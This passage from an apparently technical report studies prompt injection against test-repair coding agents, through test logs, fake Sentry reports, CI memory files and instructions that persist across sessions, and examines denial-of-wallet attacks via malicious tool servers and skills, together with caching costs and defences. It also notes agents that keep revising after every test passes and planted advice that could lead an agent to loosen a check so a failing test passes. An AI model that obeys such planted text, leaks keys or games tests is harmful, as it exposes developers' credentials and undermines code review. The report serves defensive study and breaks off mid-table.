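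Summarising was the most vulnerable task. Text that imitated the log's structure succeeded in 96% of summaries without defences and in 38% with the strongest defence. A harness that has a model summarise a long test log before the repair would rely on the same task. However, Pandey and Bhujang tested only GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so their rates are a poor guide to how current models would behave.

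### Fake error reports sent through Sentry

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (June 2026) describes an attack on widely used coding agents through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running applications. Each Sentry customer has a key for submitting reports, and many websites include theirs in code that any visitor can read. Sentry considers this safe because the key can only submit reports, not read them.

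An attacker can use the key to send Sentry a fake error report containing advice formatted like Sentry's own. When a developer asks an agent to fix the open errors, the agent fetches the report and may run the attacker's command with all of the developer's privileges. The command can then collect cloud keys and repository logins from the developer's machine. Firewalls and similar products don't catch this, because the developer has authorised the agent to take each of these steps.

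Tenet Security found 2,388 organisations whose keys would let an attacker submit fake reports, though some of them may have no agent that reads the reports. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, the attack succeeded 85% of the time in controlled tests on agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* reports that the tests covered more than 100 real-world targets.

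Tenet Security sells security for AI agents, and its conclusion that the attack can now be stopped only in the running agent suits its business. The 85% figure therefore deserves more caution than one from researchers with nothing to sell. The mechanism isn't in much doubt. The Next Web reports that Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its cause, calling it "technically not defensible", and added a filter that blocks one specific piece of text.

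### Warnings and filters

The simplest defence is to tell the model what not to do. In Shah's tests, telling models not to execute fixes reduced the rate of copying planted commands to below 2% for every model except Llama 3.3. A repair agent can't follow that instruction because its job is to apply fixes. A developer could give it a narrower instruction, such as never to run a command that appears only in a log, but Shah didn't test one.

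The agents in Tenet Security's tests ran the planted command even when told to ignore untrusted data. This result may be compatible with Shah's. Shah's instruction prohibits a whole class of action, whereas an agent told to ignore untrusted data must first decide which data is untrusted, and the fake report was designed to look trustworthy.

Another option is an input filter, a separate program that scans text for signs of an attack before the model reads it. Shah ran three on the 32 attacks in log form. Microsoft's caught one, Google's caught none, and an open-source filter caught one but also flagged a harmless record. Amazon's filter didn't inspect tool results. Yet the filters detected the same planted text when Shah presented it without the surrounding log. Shah thinks such filters miss attacks in logs because they learn from blunt orders, and because timestamps, service names and stack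 traces make planted text look like ordinary operations.

If that is right, a harness might catch more planted instructions by passing each quoted value to the filter separately, although it would first have to find where each value begins and ends.

Pandey and Bhujang tried a simpler filter that replaced suspicious phrases. It lowered the attacks' average success rate from 17.3% to 13.2%, but in the classification task, false claims of authority succeeded slightly more often with the filter (22%) than without it (15%). That difference is within the margin of error, so the filter probably didn't help there.

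Even a much better filter would let some attacks through. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) points out that vendors advertise filters that catch 95% of attacks, and that in web security this is "very much a failing grade".

The harness can also check the commands the model issues. Shah found this partly effective, because dangerous commands are easier to recognise than dangerous advice. He suggests allowing reads automatically, asking a person to approve changes, and blocking shell commands and changes to access rights. This works less well for test repair, because the agent has to run the tests and can also edit the code they execute. Permission to run the tests is therefore close to permission to run anything, so the machine that runs them also needs limits.

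### Memory files on build machines

The effect of planted text also depends on where the harness puts it. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested agents that review pull requests on real CI machines. For each run, they created a temporary repository, launched the attack and checked the outcome. They tried 11 attacks on agents from four providers. In every setup, a stranger's pull request could start the agent without anyone's approval.

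Researchers planted some instructions in a pull request's description and others in a project memory file that the pull request added. The CI system copies the proposed files onto the machine, and the harness then loads the memory file as though the project's owners had written it. In one comparison, an instruction to reveal a key failed in all five runs with each of three Gemini models when it was in the description, but succeeded every time when it was in the memory file.

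Two memory-file attacks both worked on seven of the nine models, failing only on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Attacks through descriptions and similar text mostly failed, except on GPT-4o mini. Each attack was run only five times, and Isbarov and colleagues calculate that an attack that fails all five could still have a true success rate as high as 43.4%.

Test output has even less authority in the context than a pull request's description, so a model should be at least as likely to resist an instruction planted in a test log. However, the Sentry attack also arrived as tool output and reportedly succeeded most of the time. One possible reason is that advice on fixing an error fits what the developer has just requested, while an order to reveal a key does not. If the payment agent works on a branch from an outside contributor, the harness may load the contributor's memory file before any test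 has run, and shortening the test log would not remove instructions in that file.

The same experiments cast doubt on tests that only simulate an agent's tools. Isbarov and colleagues ran three simulated benchmarks on 69 possible attack routes, of which 14 worked on real machines. The benchmark that was most accurate at finding real attacks missed 10 of the 14 and predicted success for 8 of the 55 routes that failed. One reason is that the standard step for copying a repository onto a CI machine leaves a login token on the disk, which the simulations didn't reproduce. LogJack's harness never ran the dangerous commands either, so its rates measure what models attempted. A real machine might have blocked some of those attempts, or contained more that a successful attack could steal.

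### From the log into later sessions

An attacker who can't add a memory file may be able to get the agent to write one. Li and colleagues tested how easily this happens in a September 2026 study of 12 harnesses. They identified 1,761 possible paths for text to move from one context source to another that has more authority or lasts longer. For each path, their software planted a harmless instruction in the first source and ran the agent. The software then deleted the original instruction, started a new session with an unrelated task, and checked whether the instruction had survived.

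With GPT-5.5, the new session loaded the instruction for 1,315 of the paths, and the agent followed it for 1,034, or nearly 59% of all the paths. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini gave almost the same results. These are not success rates for test logs, because only 30 of the 282 sources in the study enter the context as tool output. The instructions were also harmless, so a model had less reason to refuse them than harmful ones. But the software used simple wording, and Li and colleagues expect a skilled attacker could do better.

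Suppose the payment agent reads the outside user's line on Monday and copies it into the project's memory file. On Tuesday the team switches from sending full logs to sending only failure records. The line is still in the context, now with a higher role, and the failure records don't show where it came from. A team can guard against this by reviewing changes to memory and configuration files as carefully as changes to code. Ten of the 12 harnesses could change their own configuration when running in a mode that skips human approval.

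OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged the findings, and new versions of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline mitigate the attacks. Li and colleagues are also discussing with vendors whether harnesses could load fewer sources.

### Newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are no longer the best available, and their successors resist injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8. Resistance improved again in September, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Repeating LogJack with current models would probably produce much lower rates.

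The rates also vary with the setting, so a good score in one test doesn't carry over to another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in Anthropic's constrained coding test, but the model copied planted commands in 8.8% of LogJack trials. When Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

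If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If attempts were independent, a 17.8% success rate per attempt would give the attacker a more than 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. The measured rate rose much more slowly, which suggests that attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and keep failing in others, however often the attacker tries. Repetition still helps the attacker, and submitting a web form 200 times takes almost no effort.

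Attacks on recent models still succeed. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a working attack that used injection to run unauthorised code through Claude Code and Codex, with models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A team choosing a model for the payment agent should prefer one that resists injection, but it also needs to limit the damage when an injection succeeds.

### Private data, untrusted text and a channel out

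Willison names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The payment agent meets the first two when it reads the full log, which contains both the database password and the outside user's line. The external channel could be a web request, a comment on a public pull request, or an image link whose address includes the password.

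Removing any one condition blocks the theft. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) applies this to software development and suggests that untrusted content is probably the easiest condition for most people to remove, because they can keep their agents away from public issue trackers and arbitrary web pages. It may be the hardest to remove in test repair, because the agent has to read the output of a failing test, and that output may contain text written by an outsider.

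Closing the channel is more practical. The harness can download the packages the tests need, then run the agent in a container, an isolated environment with restricted network access. It also has to control what the agent posts, since a public comment requires no unusual network access. Synthetic fixtures, temporary passwords and redaction can remove private data, so that a successful injection exposes little of value. *Agentic AI and Security* also recommends dividing the work so that no single stage meets all three conditions.

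These conditions cover theft, but planted text can do other kinds of damage. In one attack that Isbarov and colleagues tested, a pull request added insecure code and a memory file that put that kind of flaw outside the scope of the review. Claude missed the flaw, which it had reported when the memory file was absent. The attack used no secret or command. In the payment service, planted advice could lead the agent to make the failing test pass by loosening the check on refund amounts. Running the agent on an isolated machine with no secrets wouldn't prevent that damaging edit.

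### What a shorter context removes

In the payment example, the outside user's line is in the 60,000-token log but not in the three failure records. An agent that receives only the records can't follow that line, however the attacker phrased it. None of the filters, warnings or models in these studies guarantees that. Almost all of the log comes from tests that passed, so an attacker who doesn't know which tests will fail has little chance of getting a line into the records.

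In the closest experiment to this, Isbarov and colleagues tested a defence that removed every file in the format used for memory files before the agent started. This cut the number of successful attacks from nine out of nine to three, but the agent then completed four of five ordinary review tasks instead of all five. Two of the surviving attacks were in the pull request's description, which a reviewer has to read, and the third was meant to run up charges. Only settings that blocked automatic review for contributors outside a trusted list stopped all nine attacks.

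Context scoping has the same limit in test repair. Suppose a recorded customer request contains a strange note, the note breaks the refund code, and the failing assertion prints it. The failure record will then include the note as evidence of what went wrong. An attacker can arrange this deliberately, because error reports usually quote the input that caused the error. Pandey and Bhujang had the model process log entries one at a time, which is about as narrow as a context can get, and still recorded the 96% success rate in summaries. In the Sentry attack, the fake report was what the developer had asked the agent to fix.

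A planted line that survives may also be more prominent. A 60-token line makes up 0.1% of the full log but 4% of the failure records. It's unclear whether this makes a model more likely to follow the planted instruction, because none of these studies varied the amount of surrounding text while keeping the attack the same. LogJack's attacks could be used to test this by adding varying amounts of ordinary log lines around each one.

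A harness could narrow the record further by describing a quoted value instead of including it. "Text of 212 characters where a number was expected" contains nothing an attacker wrote and is often enough to find the fault. But if the fault depends on one particular character, as it did with the `#` in the database password, the agent needs the value itself. It may then open the recorded request to find it, which brings the planted line into the context.

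## How one large log is paid for many times

The harness sends the whole history with every call, so the customer pays for a log again each time. The cost of a log therefore depends on both its length and when it arrives.

### Counting the input

Suppose a session has N calls and a first prompt of P tokens. Every call includes that prompt, which adds N·P tokens of input over the session. Now suppose that output k, with L<sub>k</sub> tokens, joins the history after call c<sub>k</sub>. The first c<sub>k</sub> calls don't contain it, and the other N − c<sub>k</sub> calls each contain one copy. Adding up the copies of every output gives

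total input = N·P + Σ L<sub>k</sub>·(N − c<sub>k</sub>)

In the payment example, N is 20 and P is 10,000, so the first prompt accounts for 200,000 tokens. The harness sends the three logs 19, 13 and 7 times:

60,000 × (19 + 13 + 7) = 2,340,000

The total is 2,540,000 tokens, although the three test runs printed only 180,000. Three sets of failure records would instead add 1,500 × 39 = 58,500 tokens, for a total of 258,500, so the ratio is about ten to one. Both totals leave out the model's replies and all other tool output, and including them would lower the ratio.

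A simpler case shows how the total grows with the length of the session. If an output of T tokens follows every call except the last, the harness sends the first output N − 1 times, the second N − 2 times, and so on down to one. Those numbers add up to N(N − 1)/2, so

total input = N·P + T·N(N − 1)/2

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) reach the same formula in *Persistent Billable State*, a study of attacks that run up a victim's bill. The second term grows with the square of N. With outputs of 5,000 tokens, it comes to 950,000 input tokens for 20 calls and 3,900,000 for 40, so doubling the number of calls makes it about four times as large.

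The first formula also gives the number of tokens sent in one wasted step. A twenty-first call in the payment example would send 190,000 tokens with the full logs and 14,500 with the records, even if the model only thanked the user.

### Prices with and without caching

In late 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* both list a price of $8 per million input tokens for each company's strongest general model. At that rate, the input for the payment repair costs $20.32 with full logs and $2.07 with failure records. Most customers would pay much less than $20 with full logs because of prompt caching.

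A model calculates a set of intermediate values for each token in a prompt. The provider can store these values and reuse them for a later prompt, but only up to the first difference between the two prompts, because each token's values depend on everything before it. If one character near the beginning changes, the provider has to recalculate everything after it.

Storing text in the cache usually costs slightly more than ordinary input, and reading it back costs far less. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a five-minute cache write at 1.25 times the ordinary input price, or $10 per million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. A cache read on the same model costs $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the ordinary price.

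If caching works perfectly in the payment example, the provider writes each piece of text to the cache once and reads it in every later call. Full logs then take 190,000 tokens of writes and 2,350,000 of reads, compared with 14,500 of writes and 244,000 of reads for failure records. The first three columns of figures below are prices per million tokens, and the other four are the input cost of one repair.

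| Model | Input | Cache write | Cache read | Full logs, no caching | Records, no caching | Full logs, cached | Records, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $10.00 | $0.20 | $20.32 | $2.07 | $2.37 | $0.19 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $10.00 | $0.40 | $20.32 | $2.07 | $2.84 | $0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $2.50 | $0.20 | $5.08 | $0.52 | $0.95 | $0.09 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $2.50 | $0.10 | $5.08 | $0.52 | $0.71 | $0.06 |
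| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | none listed | $0.075 | $1.91 | $0.19 | $0.32 | $0.03 |

The Gemini figures use the ordinary input price for the first copy and leave out Google's storage charge of $0.50 per million tokens per hour.

Caching reduces the cost of the full logs by 81% to 88%. On Fable 5.2, the difference in cost between logs and records falls from $18.25 to $2.18. The cost ratio rises slightly, to 11 or 12 to one. Cache writes make up most of the remaining cost of the full logs, which require 13 times as many of them as the records do.

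The ratio falls once the model's replies are included. If each of the 20 replies has 1,000 tokens, at Fable 5.2's output price of $40 per million, the replies cost $0.80 to generate and another $0.22 to send back as history. The repair then costs about $3.39 with full logs and $1.22 with records. This ratio of less than three to one is probably a better guide to an actual bill than the ten-to-one ratio of token counts.

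Caching saves somewhat less in practice than in the perfect case. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) tested web-research agents on four models, with 40 sessions for each model and caching method. It compared these with sessions in which a random string at the start of the prompt prevented any reuse. The best method for each model cut costs by 41% to 80%. Most of the saving came from caching the agents' 10,000-token instructions, and caching the search results as well made little difference. The result for search results may not apply to test repair, where a single log can be six times as long as the first prompt.

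### Losing the cache

Cached text expires. Claude Code uses the five-minute cache by default when the customer pays by the token, and each call that reads the cache restarts the five minutes. Five minutes is long enough for most steps in a repair, but a large test suite can take longer to run.

Suppose the payment suite takes 12 minutes. The cache expires during each run, so the provider has to process the entire history again at the write price. On Fable 5.2, this raises the cost of the repair from $2.37 to $4.43 with full logs, and from $0.19 to $0.53 with records. Anthropic also sells a one-hour cache, with writes at twice the ordinary input price. Using it would lower the cost to $3.51 with full logs and $0.28 with records, so it is worth buying here, but it would waste money for a suite that finishes in two minutes.

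Editing the history also breaks the cache, which makes it hard to save money by removing old logs. Suppose a harness deletes D tokens from the middle of the history, with S tokens after them and m calls still to come. If r is the price of a cache read and w the price of a write, the deletion saves D·r·m, because the remaining calls no longer read the deleted text. It costs S·(w − r), because the next call has to write everything after the gap instead of reading it. The deletion pays only if

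D·r·m > S·(w − r)

In the payment example, a harness might delete the first log just before call 15. The second and third logs come after it, so S is 120,000, and six calls remain. On Fable 5.2, the deletion saves $0.07 and costs $1.18. Without caching, the same deletion would save $2.88.

Anthropic offers a feature that automatically clears old tool results, but its *Context editing* warns that each clearing invalidates the cache from that point. By default, the feature starts clearing when the prompt passes 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent tool results. In the payment example, it would remove the first log at call 8, just after the second log arrives. This is a good time because the provider would have to write the second log to the cache anyway. The removal saves $0.16 over the remaining calls, but rewriting the cache costs more than that if the agent has accumulated more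 than about 16,000 tokens of source files and replies since the first log. A developer can set a minimum amount to clear so that the feature doesn't invalidate the cache to remove something small.

Steep discounts on cache reads have made it less worthwhile to clean up a log already in the history, because everything after it must be cached again. The extra price of writing a token to the cache instead of reading it, w − r, is 11.5 times the read price r on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 49 times on Fable 5.2. Cutting the log down before it enters the history avoids this cost, since nothing after it has been cached yet, and saves both the write and all the later reads of the removed text.

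Harnesses also break the cache by mistake. In *Silent and Costly*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined 120 caching bugs that developers fixed in ten popular open-source agents. In OpenClaw, the harness removed old images from the history after three turns, which forced the provider to rebuild the cache each time. A component of Hermes-Agent reassembled the instructions on every turn, which raised costs by about 75%. Other agents put the current time near the start of the prompt, so no two prompts began the same way.

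Of the 120 bugs, 108 caused no error. The agent gave the same answers, but more slowly and at a higher price, so ordinary tests would not have caught the fault. In 23 cases, caching worked but the agent miscounted or misreported the cached tokens. A team checking whether its cache works should look at the usage figures the provider returns, not only the total the agent displays.

### Waiting, overflow and repeated runs

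A long history also takes time to process. Lumer and colleagues found that the best caching method cut the time models took to begin replying by 6% to 31%. Caching everything made GPT-4o 8.8% slower to begin, perhaps because storing search results took time and they were seldom reused. For test repair, the test suite may well cause the larger delay, since three 12-minute runs take 36 minutes however quickly the model reads the results.

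Computer time for the tests is cheap by comparison. OpenAI charges $0.12 for 20 minutes in a container with 4 GB of memory, so 36 minutes would cost about $0.22. A run can still be expensive if it adds another log to the history. For example, running the full suite again after call 16 would add 240,000 input tokens over the last four calls.

Agents sometimes keep working when there is nothing left to fix. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) gave agents programming problems along with all the tests and a way to run them. Some kept revising a solution after seeing it pass every test. The problems were smaller than a typical repair in a large project, so this may be more or less common in such projects. But even a few unnecessary calls are costly in a long session.

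The payment session is far from filling a current context window. Its history ends at 190,000 tokens, while recent Claude models accept a million and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a limit of 1,050,000 for that model. Passing a million tokens would take 17 full logs or more than 600 sets of failure records. Some prices rise well before that point. Google doubles its price per input token for its third-generation Gemini Pro model when a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens, and a fourth log would take the payment session over that limit.

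Compacting the history before the window fills also costs money. Anthropic explains that Claude Code sends the history to a model and asks for a summary. For the payment session's 190,000 tokens on Fable 5.2, reading the history would cost about $0.04 from a working cache and $1.52 after the cache has expired, plus the cost of writing the summary. A developer who compacts a session before lunch therefore pays much less than one who does it afterwards, when the cache has expired.

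Compaction can also lose something the agent needs. If the summary leaves out the exact value in a failed assertion, the agent may have to run the suite again, and the harness will then add another full log. Zhang, Xia and colleagues compared three ways of treating old tool output on two providers' models. Keeping all of it raised the average cost of a session by 21.2% to 35.9%, after allowing for caching. That increase is much smaller than the gap in the payment example, which has unusually long outputs that arrive early. But when the harness deleted old output, agents completed only two of the 12 tasks that depended on it, compared with 10 and 11 when the harness shortened it by fixed rules.

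### What coding agents spend

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best broad measurement of ordinary token use. Eight models each tried four times to fix each of 500 real software faults from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of coding agents. The agents carried their full history from call to call, as the payment agent does. On average, they used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code without tools, mainly because of repeated input.

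Across one model's attempts at the same fault, the highest token count was typically about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times the lowest. Using more tokens didn't reliably produce a better result. Success rates rose slightly from the attempts with the lowest token counts to those with the next lowest, then levelled off. The attempts with high token counts included more repeated viewing and editing of the same files.

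Bai and colleagues also broke down the cost for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cache reads were the largest expense in every phase, from setup to final checks. As the formula predicts, cache reads in a session they traced call by call rose steadily as the history grew, and sudden jumps in cost came when new material, including test results, entered the context.

A later study, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026), found a different breakdown of costs. Smékal ran a newer model, Kimi K3, 2,700 times on five tasks from the same benchmark. The provider served 96.3% of the input from its cache. Output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost, and uncached input made up another 13.4% of the cost. Smékal concludes that trimming the context affects only a minority of the cost, and that reducing the number of calls would save more.

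This is the strongest evidence against expecting large savings from shorter logs, but the tasks involved much less output than the payment example. When Smékal gave the agent raw test output as its description of the task, that output was only 483 to 983 tokens long. A team whose test runs already print so little has almost nothing to trim. When the model was set to think briefly, the raw output also made the agent cheaper on four of the five tasks than any other description except one that gave it the answer. A short, concrete account of the failure seems to be a good starting point for a repair, which favours the 1,500-token records over a longer explanation or the full log.

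The average run cost $0.12 at the lowest thinking setting and $0.56 at the highest. Repeated runs with identical instructions typically varied by a factor of about 1.34 on either side of the average. No change in the task description affected this relative variation, but cheaper runs varied less in dollars. The variation could easily hide a 10% saving in a comparison of two single runs, so a team measuring the effect of shorter logs should run each version several times.

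Asking the agent for an estimate in advance helps little. All eight models in the study by Bai and colleagues underestimated their own use, and their predictions correlated only weakly or moderately with the actual figures. Smékal had more success using a single 11-cent trial run to predict the cost of other settings for the same task. The typical error was 36%, compared with 161% without a trial.

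### Do falling prices make this unimportant?

Token prices have fallen. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less for input and output than Fable 5.1, the model it replaced. OpenAI cut the price of a cache read from $1.00 on GPT-6 Astra to $0.40 on GPT-6.2 Astra. With full logs and perfect caching, the payment repair costs $4.73 on GPT-6 Astra and $2.84 on GPT-6.2 Astra, so a team saves 40% by switching models without changing its logs.

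Longer sessions can cancel this out. Where the quadratic term dominates, making 41% more calls in a session offsets a halved price. Agents are taking on longer jobs, and Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as able to work on engineering problems for days and to direct hundreds of other agents. Prices can also rise. Google's prices for Gemini 3.8 Flash, including cached input, double on 1 January 2027.

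The objection still largely holds for a small team's costs. At 20 repairs a month on Fable 5.2, the difference between full logs and failure records is about $44, which is less than an hour of a developer's time costs in most places. A company whose CI system starts an agent after every failed run might make 1,000 repairs a day and would pay about $2,200 a day for the surplus text. Lower token prices would not reduce the text's other effects, such as exposing a password that appears in a log.

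## Denial-of-wallet attacks and spending limits

In a denial-of-wallet attack, an outsider deliberately raises the bill by adding text to the agent's history, all of which the harness resends.

### From serverless functions to agents

The term "denial of wallet" comes from serverless computing, where a cloud provider runs a customer's code whenever an event triggers it, adds machines as demand rises, and bills for the running time. A traditional denial-of-service attack floods a service with requests until it has no capacity left. A serverless application rarely runs out of capacity, so the owner gets a large bill instead. *Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) defines the attack as the intentional, mass and continual triggering of serverless functions until the victim's money runs out. Earlier names included "financial exhaustion attack" and "denial of capital".

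Kelly and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded denial-of-wallet attack, so they worked out from older techniques what one might look like. One possibility was a "leech", a program that triggers functions indefinitely but slowly enough to pass for real customers. They also noted that the obvious defence, a cap on requests or running time, saves the victim's money by refusing service, so an attacker who reaches the cap has achieved a denial of service. Spending limits on agents have the same drawback.

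OWASP applied the term "denial of wallet" to language models in its 2025 list. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the new edition focuses on cost asymmetry, where an attacker can trigger expensive computation for almost nothing. It describes request limits as insufficient and recommends controls that count tokens, spending caps, and circuit breakers that halt an agent.

With an agent, the attacker may not need to send any requests. One instruction from a developer can lead to hundreds of model calls, and the attacker only has to add more calls or make each one larger.

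### Runaway loops without an attacker

Agents also overspend by accident. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) lists 63 confirmed overruns from the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects, along with 47 related reports, such as requests for a missing spending cap. Retry loops were the largest of eight groups, with 27 of the 110 entries. In a retry loop, the agent keeps repeating a failed call and nothing tracks the total cost. Two people sorted the entries independently and agreed only moderately, so the ranking is rough. The largest reported loss was about $2,150, from a single user. Khan searched specifically for cost problems, so the collection shows that overruns recur in many projects but not how common they are.

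Denial-of-wallet attacks are intentional, but in the usage figures they look the same as accidents, with a growing history and a long series of tool calls. A cap on tokens or dollars works against both. Fixing the bug ends an accidental loop, but an attacker can learn where the cap is and stay just below it. Khan's incidents happened to real users, while the attacks described below are researchers' experiments on their own accounts and machines.

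A spending cap for one agent is easy to build. In Khan's tests, a four-line counter kept spending within the cap in all 30 trials. When several agents share a budget, they can overspend if they check the balance at the same moment and each sees enough for its own call. This happened in all 30 trials with a shared counter that didn't lock the balance during each check, and adding the lock prevented it every time. A cap enforced on the provider's servers is harder to bypass than one in the harness, but it can't limit total spending across several providers.

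### An approved tool under an attacker's control

*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang et al., September 2026) examines an attack through a tool that the victim has already approved. The developer has connected the agent to a remote service. The service's address, name and description stay the same, but the attacker has gained control of the results it returns. The attacker has no access to the victim's machine, instructions or provider account.

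In one example, a user asks the agent to find a report. The service returns 200 partial matches and a note that there is a second page. The harness adds this to the history, the model requests page 2, and the provider bills for page 1 again. A compromised service that stores CI logs could run up the payment agent's bill in the same way by always offering another page. Approving a tool determines which service the agent may call, but it doesn't limit how much text the service returns or how long that text stays in the history.

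The cost of a session with N calls is

C = Σ (p<sub>i</sub>·r<sub>in</sub> + o<sub>i</sub>·r<sub>out</sub>)

where p<sub>i</sub> and o<sub>i</sub> are the input and output tokens of call i, and r<sub>in</sub> and r<sub>out</sub> are their prices. An attacker can raise p by adding text that stays in the history, raise o by getting the model to write more, or raise N by prolonging the session. Zhang and colleagues built six attacks from these three levers.

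| Attack | What the tool returns | Sessions with a price | Average cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Padding and a request for another call | 16 | $1.43 | $3.40 |
| Changing format | The same, in varying formats and lengths | 14 | $1.18 | $2.99 |
| Cross-tool | Requests to consult other tools on the same server | 3 | $0.48 | $1.07 |
| Delayed | Short results at first, long ones later | 19 | $0.53 | $0.72 |
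| Long output | Requests for lengthy analysis | 3 | $0.29 | $0.81 |
| Scheduled | Steadily longer results that always call for one more page | 14 | $0.34 | $1.37 |
| None (honest tool) | Ordinary results | 9 | $0.014 | $0.025 |

The cross-tool attack also changed the tools' descriptions, so it required more control than the others.

### A ratio of 14,293 and what it measures

The main experiment had 243 runs on six families of models. Its headline measure, the cost amplification factor, divides all the input in a session by the input of the first call:

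CAF = Σ p<sub>i</sub> / p<sub>1</sub>

The highest value was 14,293, in a direct attack on Mistral Large. The most expensive attack session cost $3.404, about 136 times as much as the most expensive honest session ($0.025), though there were only nine honest sessions.

The two ratios differ so much partly because the first prompts were small. The users' tasks were 2 to 10 tokens long, though p<sub>1</sub> also includes anything the harness added. Even honest sessions had typical ratios between 24 and 55 on five of the six model families.

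Without an attacker, the payment repair has a ratio of 254 with full logs and 26 with failure records. If its first prompt had 100 tokens instead of 10,000, the full-log total would fall by only 8%, to 2,342,000 tokens, but the ratio would rise to 23,420, above the study's highest ratio of 14,293. The study's figure is therefore a poor guide to financial damage, and the dollar amounts are more useful.

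Zhang and colleagues also compared attacks and honest sessions that all lasted four turns. The direct attack cost 25% more than an honest session on one provider and 31% more on another, while the delayed attack cost the same or less. Most of the extra cost in the main experiment must therefore have come from longer sessions and larger results. Some models refused to continue; Llama 3.3, for example, ended all nine direct attacks within two turns.

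Most of these models are old. A separate check ran GPT-5.5 in eight sessions, and in some of them the tool added 400 tokens of padding to its results. When every result was padded, the second, third and fourth calls had 404, 812 and 1,214 extra tokens, as expected from the mechanism. The model still fetched the three pages it needed and then stopped. But the padding contained no request for further calls, so the test doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 would resist such a request.

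A single attack is cheap by the standards of current coding agents. Without an attack, the payment repair costs $2.37 on Claude Fable 5.2 with full logs and perfect caching, which is close to the cost of the worst attack in the study. An attacker would need to affect many sessions to do serious harm. If a company's CI system started 1,000 repairs a day and each cost $3.40, the daily bill would be $3,400.

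### Attacks through tool descriptions and skills

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, focused on the model's output. They made benign tool servers malicious by changing only their text, such as the descriptions of tool arguments. The agent must send a long list of numbers with each call, supposedly for calibration, and the server replies with a request for the next segment. If the agent abbreviates the list, it must resend that segment. After the last segment, the server returns the correct result.

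In a simulated agent, the attack increased output by a factor of 66 to 658, depending on the model and the set of tasks. The increase was largest for Mistral Large, which averaged 57,255 output tokens per query under attack and 87 without it. At Fable 5.2's output price, that is $2.29 per query compared with about a third of a cent. The agents usually still gave the right answer, so a user who checked only the result would not notice the attack. Two safety models that read the whole session flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. Caps on tokens and tool calls limited the cost, but the attack tended to use whatever they allowed.

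*Clawdrain* (Dong et al., 2026) put a similar scheme into a skill for the agent OpenClaw and ran it in a full installation with paid model accounts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote short scripts to generate the lists, which kept their output low, but their input still rose because every extra call resent the agent's instructions and history. In the most aggressive version of the attack, Gemini's total input rose from 13,337 to 218,697 tokens, and its cost at list prices from $0.02 to $0.29. About 91% of that input came from the cache, so the actual charge would have been lower. In the same version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used $1.01 of tokens, compared with $0.19 for an ordinary request, and failed to return the answer.

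These studies count different things:

| Study | Tokens counted | Compared with | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | All input in a session | Input of that session's first call | 14,293 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Output for one query | Output with an honest server | 658 |
| Dong and colleagues | All input for one request | Input for an ordinary request | 16.4 |
| Dong and colleagues | Output for one request | Output for an ordinary request | 15.6 |

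Only the two output ratios are roughly comparable. The simulated agents started from a much lower baseline and had a single tool per task, whereas OpenClaw has a shell in which a model can write scripts. Coding agents also have a shell, so the ratios of about 16 are probably a better guide to what a test-repair agent would face.

### Keeping, dropping or compressing old results

A harness can weaken these attacks by changing what it keeps from earlier tool results. Zhang and colleagues' study, mentioned earlier, compared three policies for old tool output across 144 sessions on two providers, Groq and Mistral. The first policy kept everything, the second replaced each earlier result with a short note of its source, and the third replaced it with a summary of its facts that the harness produced by fixed rules.

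Compression saved almost as much money as deletion. On Mistral, keeping everything cost 30.0% more than compressing and 35.9% more than deleting. On Groq, it cost 21.2% and 22.3% more, respectively. The typical saving was only about a hundredth of a cent because the sessions were so short, so the percentages matter more than the amounts.

Agents also completed most of the tasks that depended on earlier results when those results were compressed, but failed most of them when the results were deleted. The tasks suited compression because each result contained a few definite facts for the agent to add, sort or join. A test log is less orderly, and a compression rule that drops the wrong line could hide the cause of a failure.

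### Four limits on a session

Compression doesn't limit how many more calls a tool can trigger, so Zhang and colleagues added limits in the harness on the size of the prompt, its growth from one call to the next, the number of tool turns, and the money spent. They tested three sets of thresholds.

| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens in one call | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
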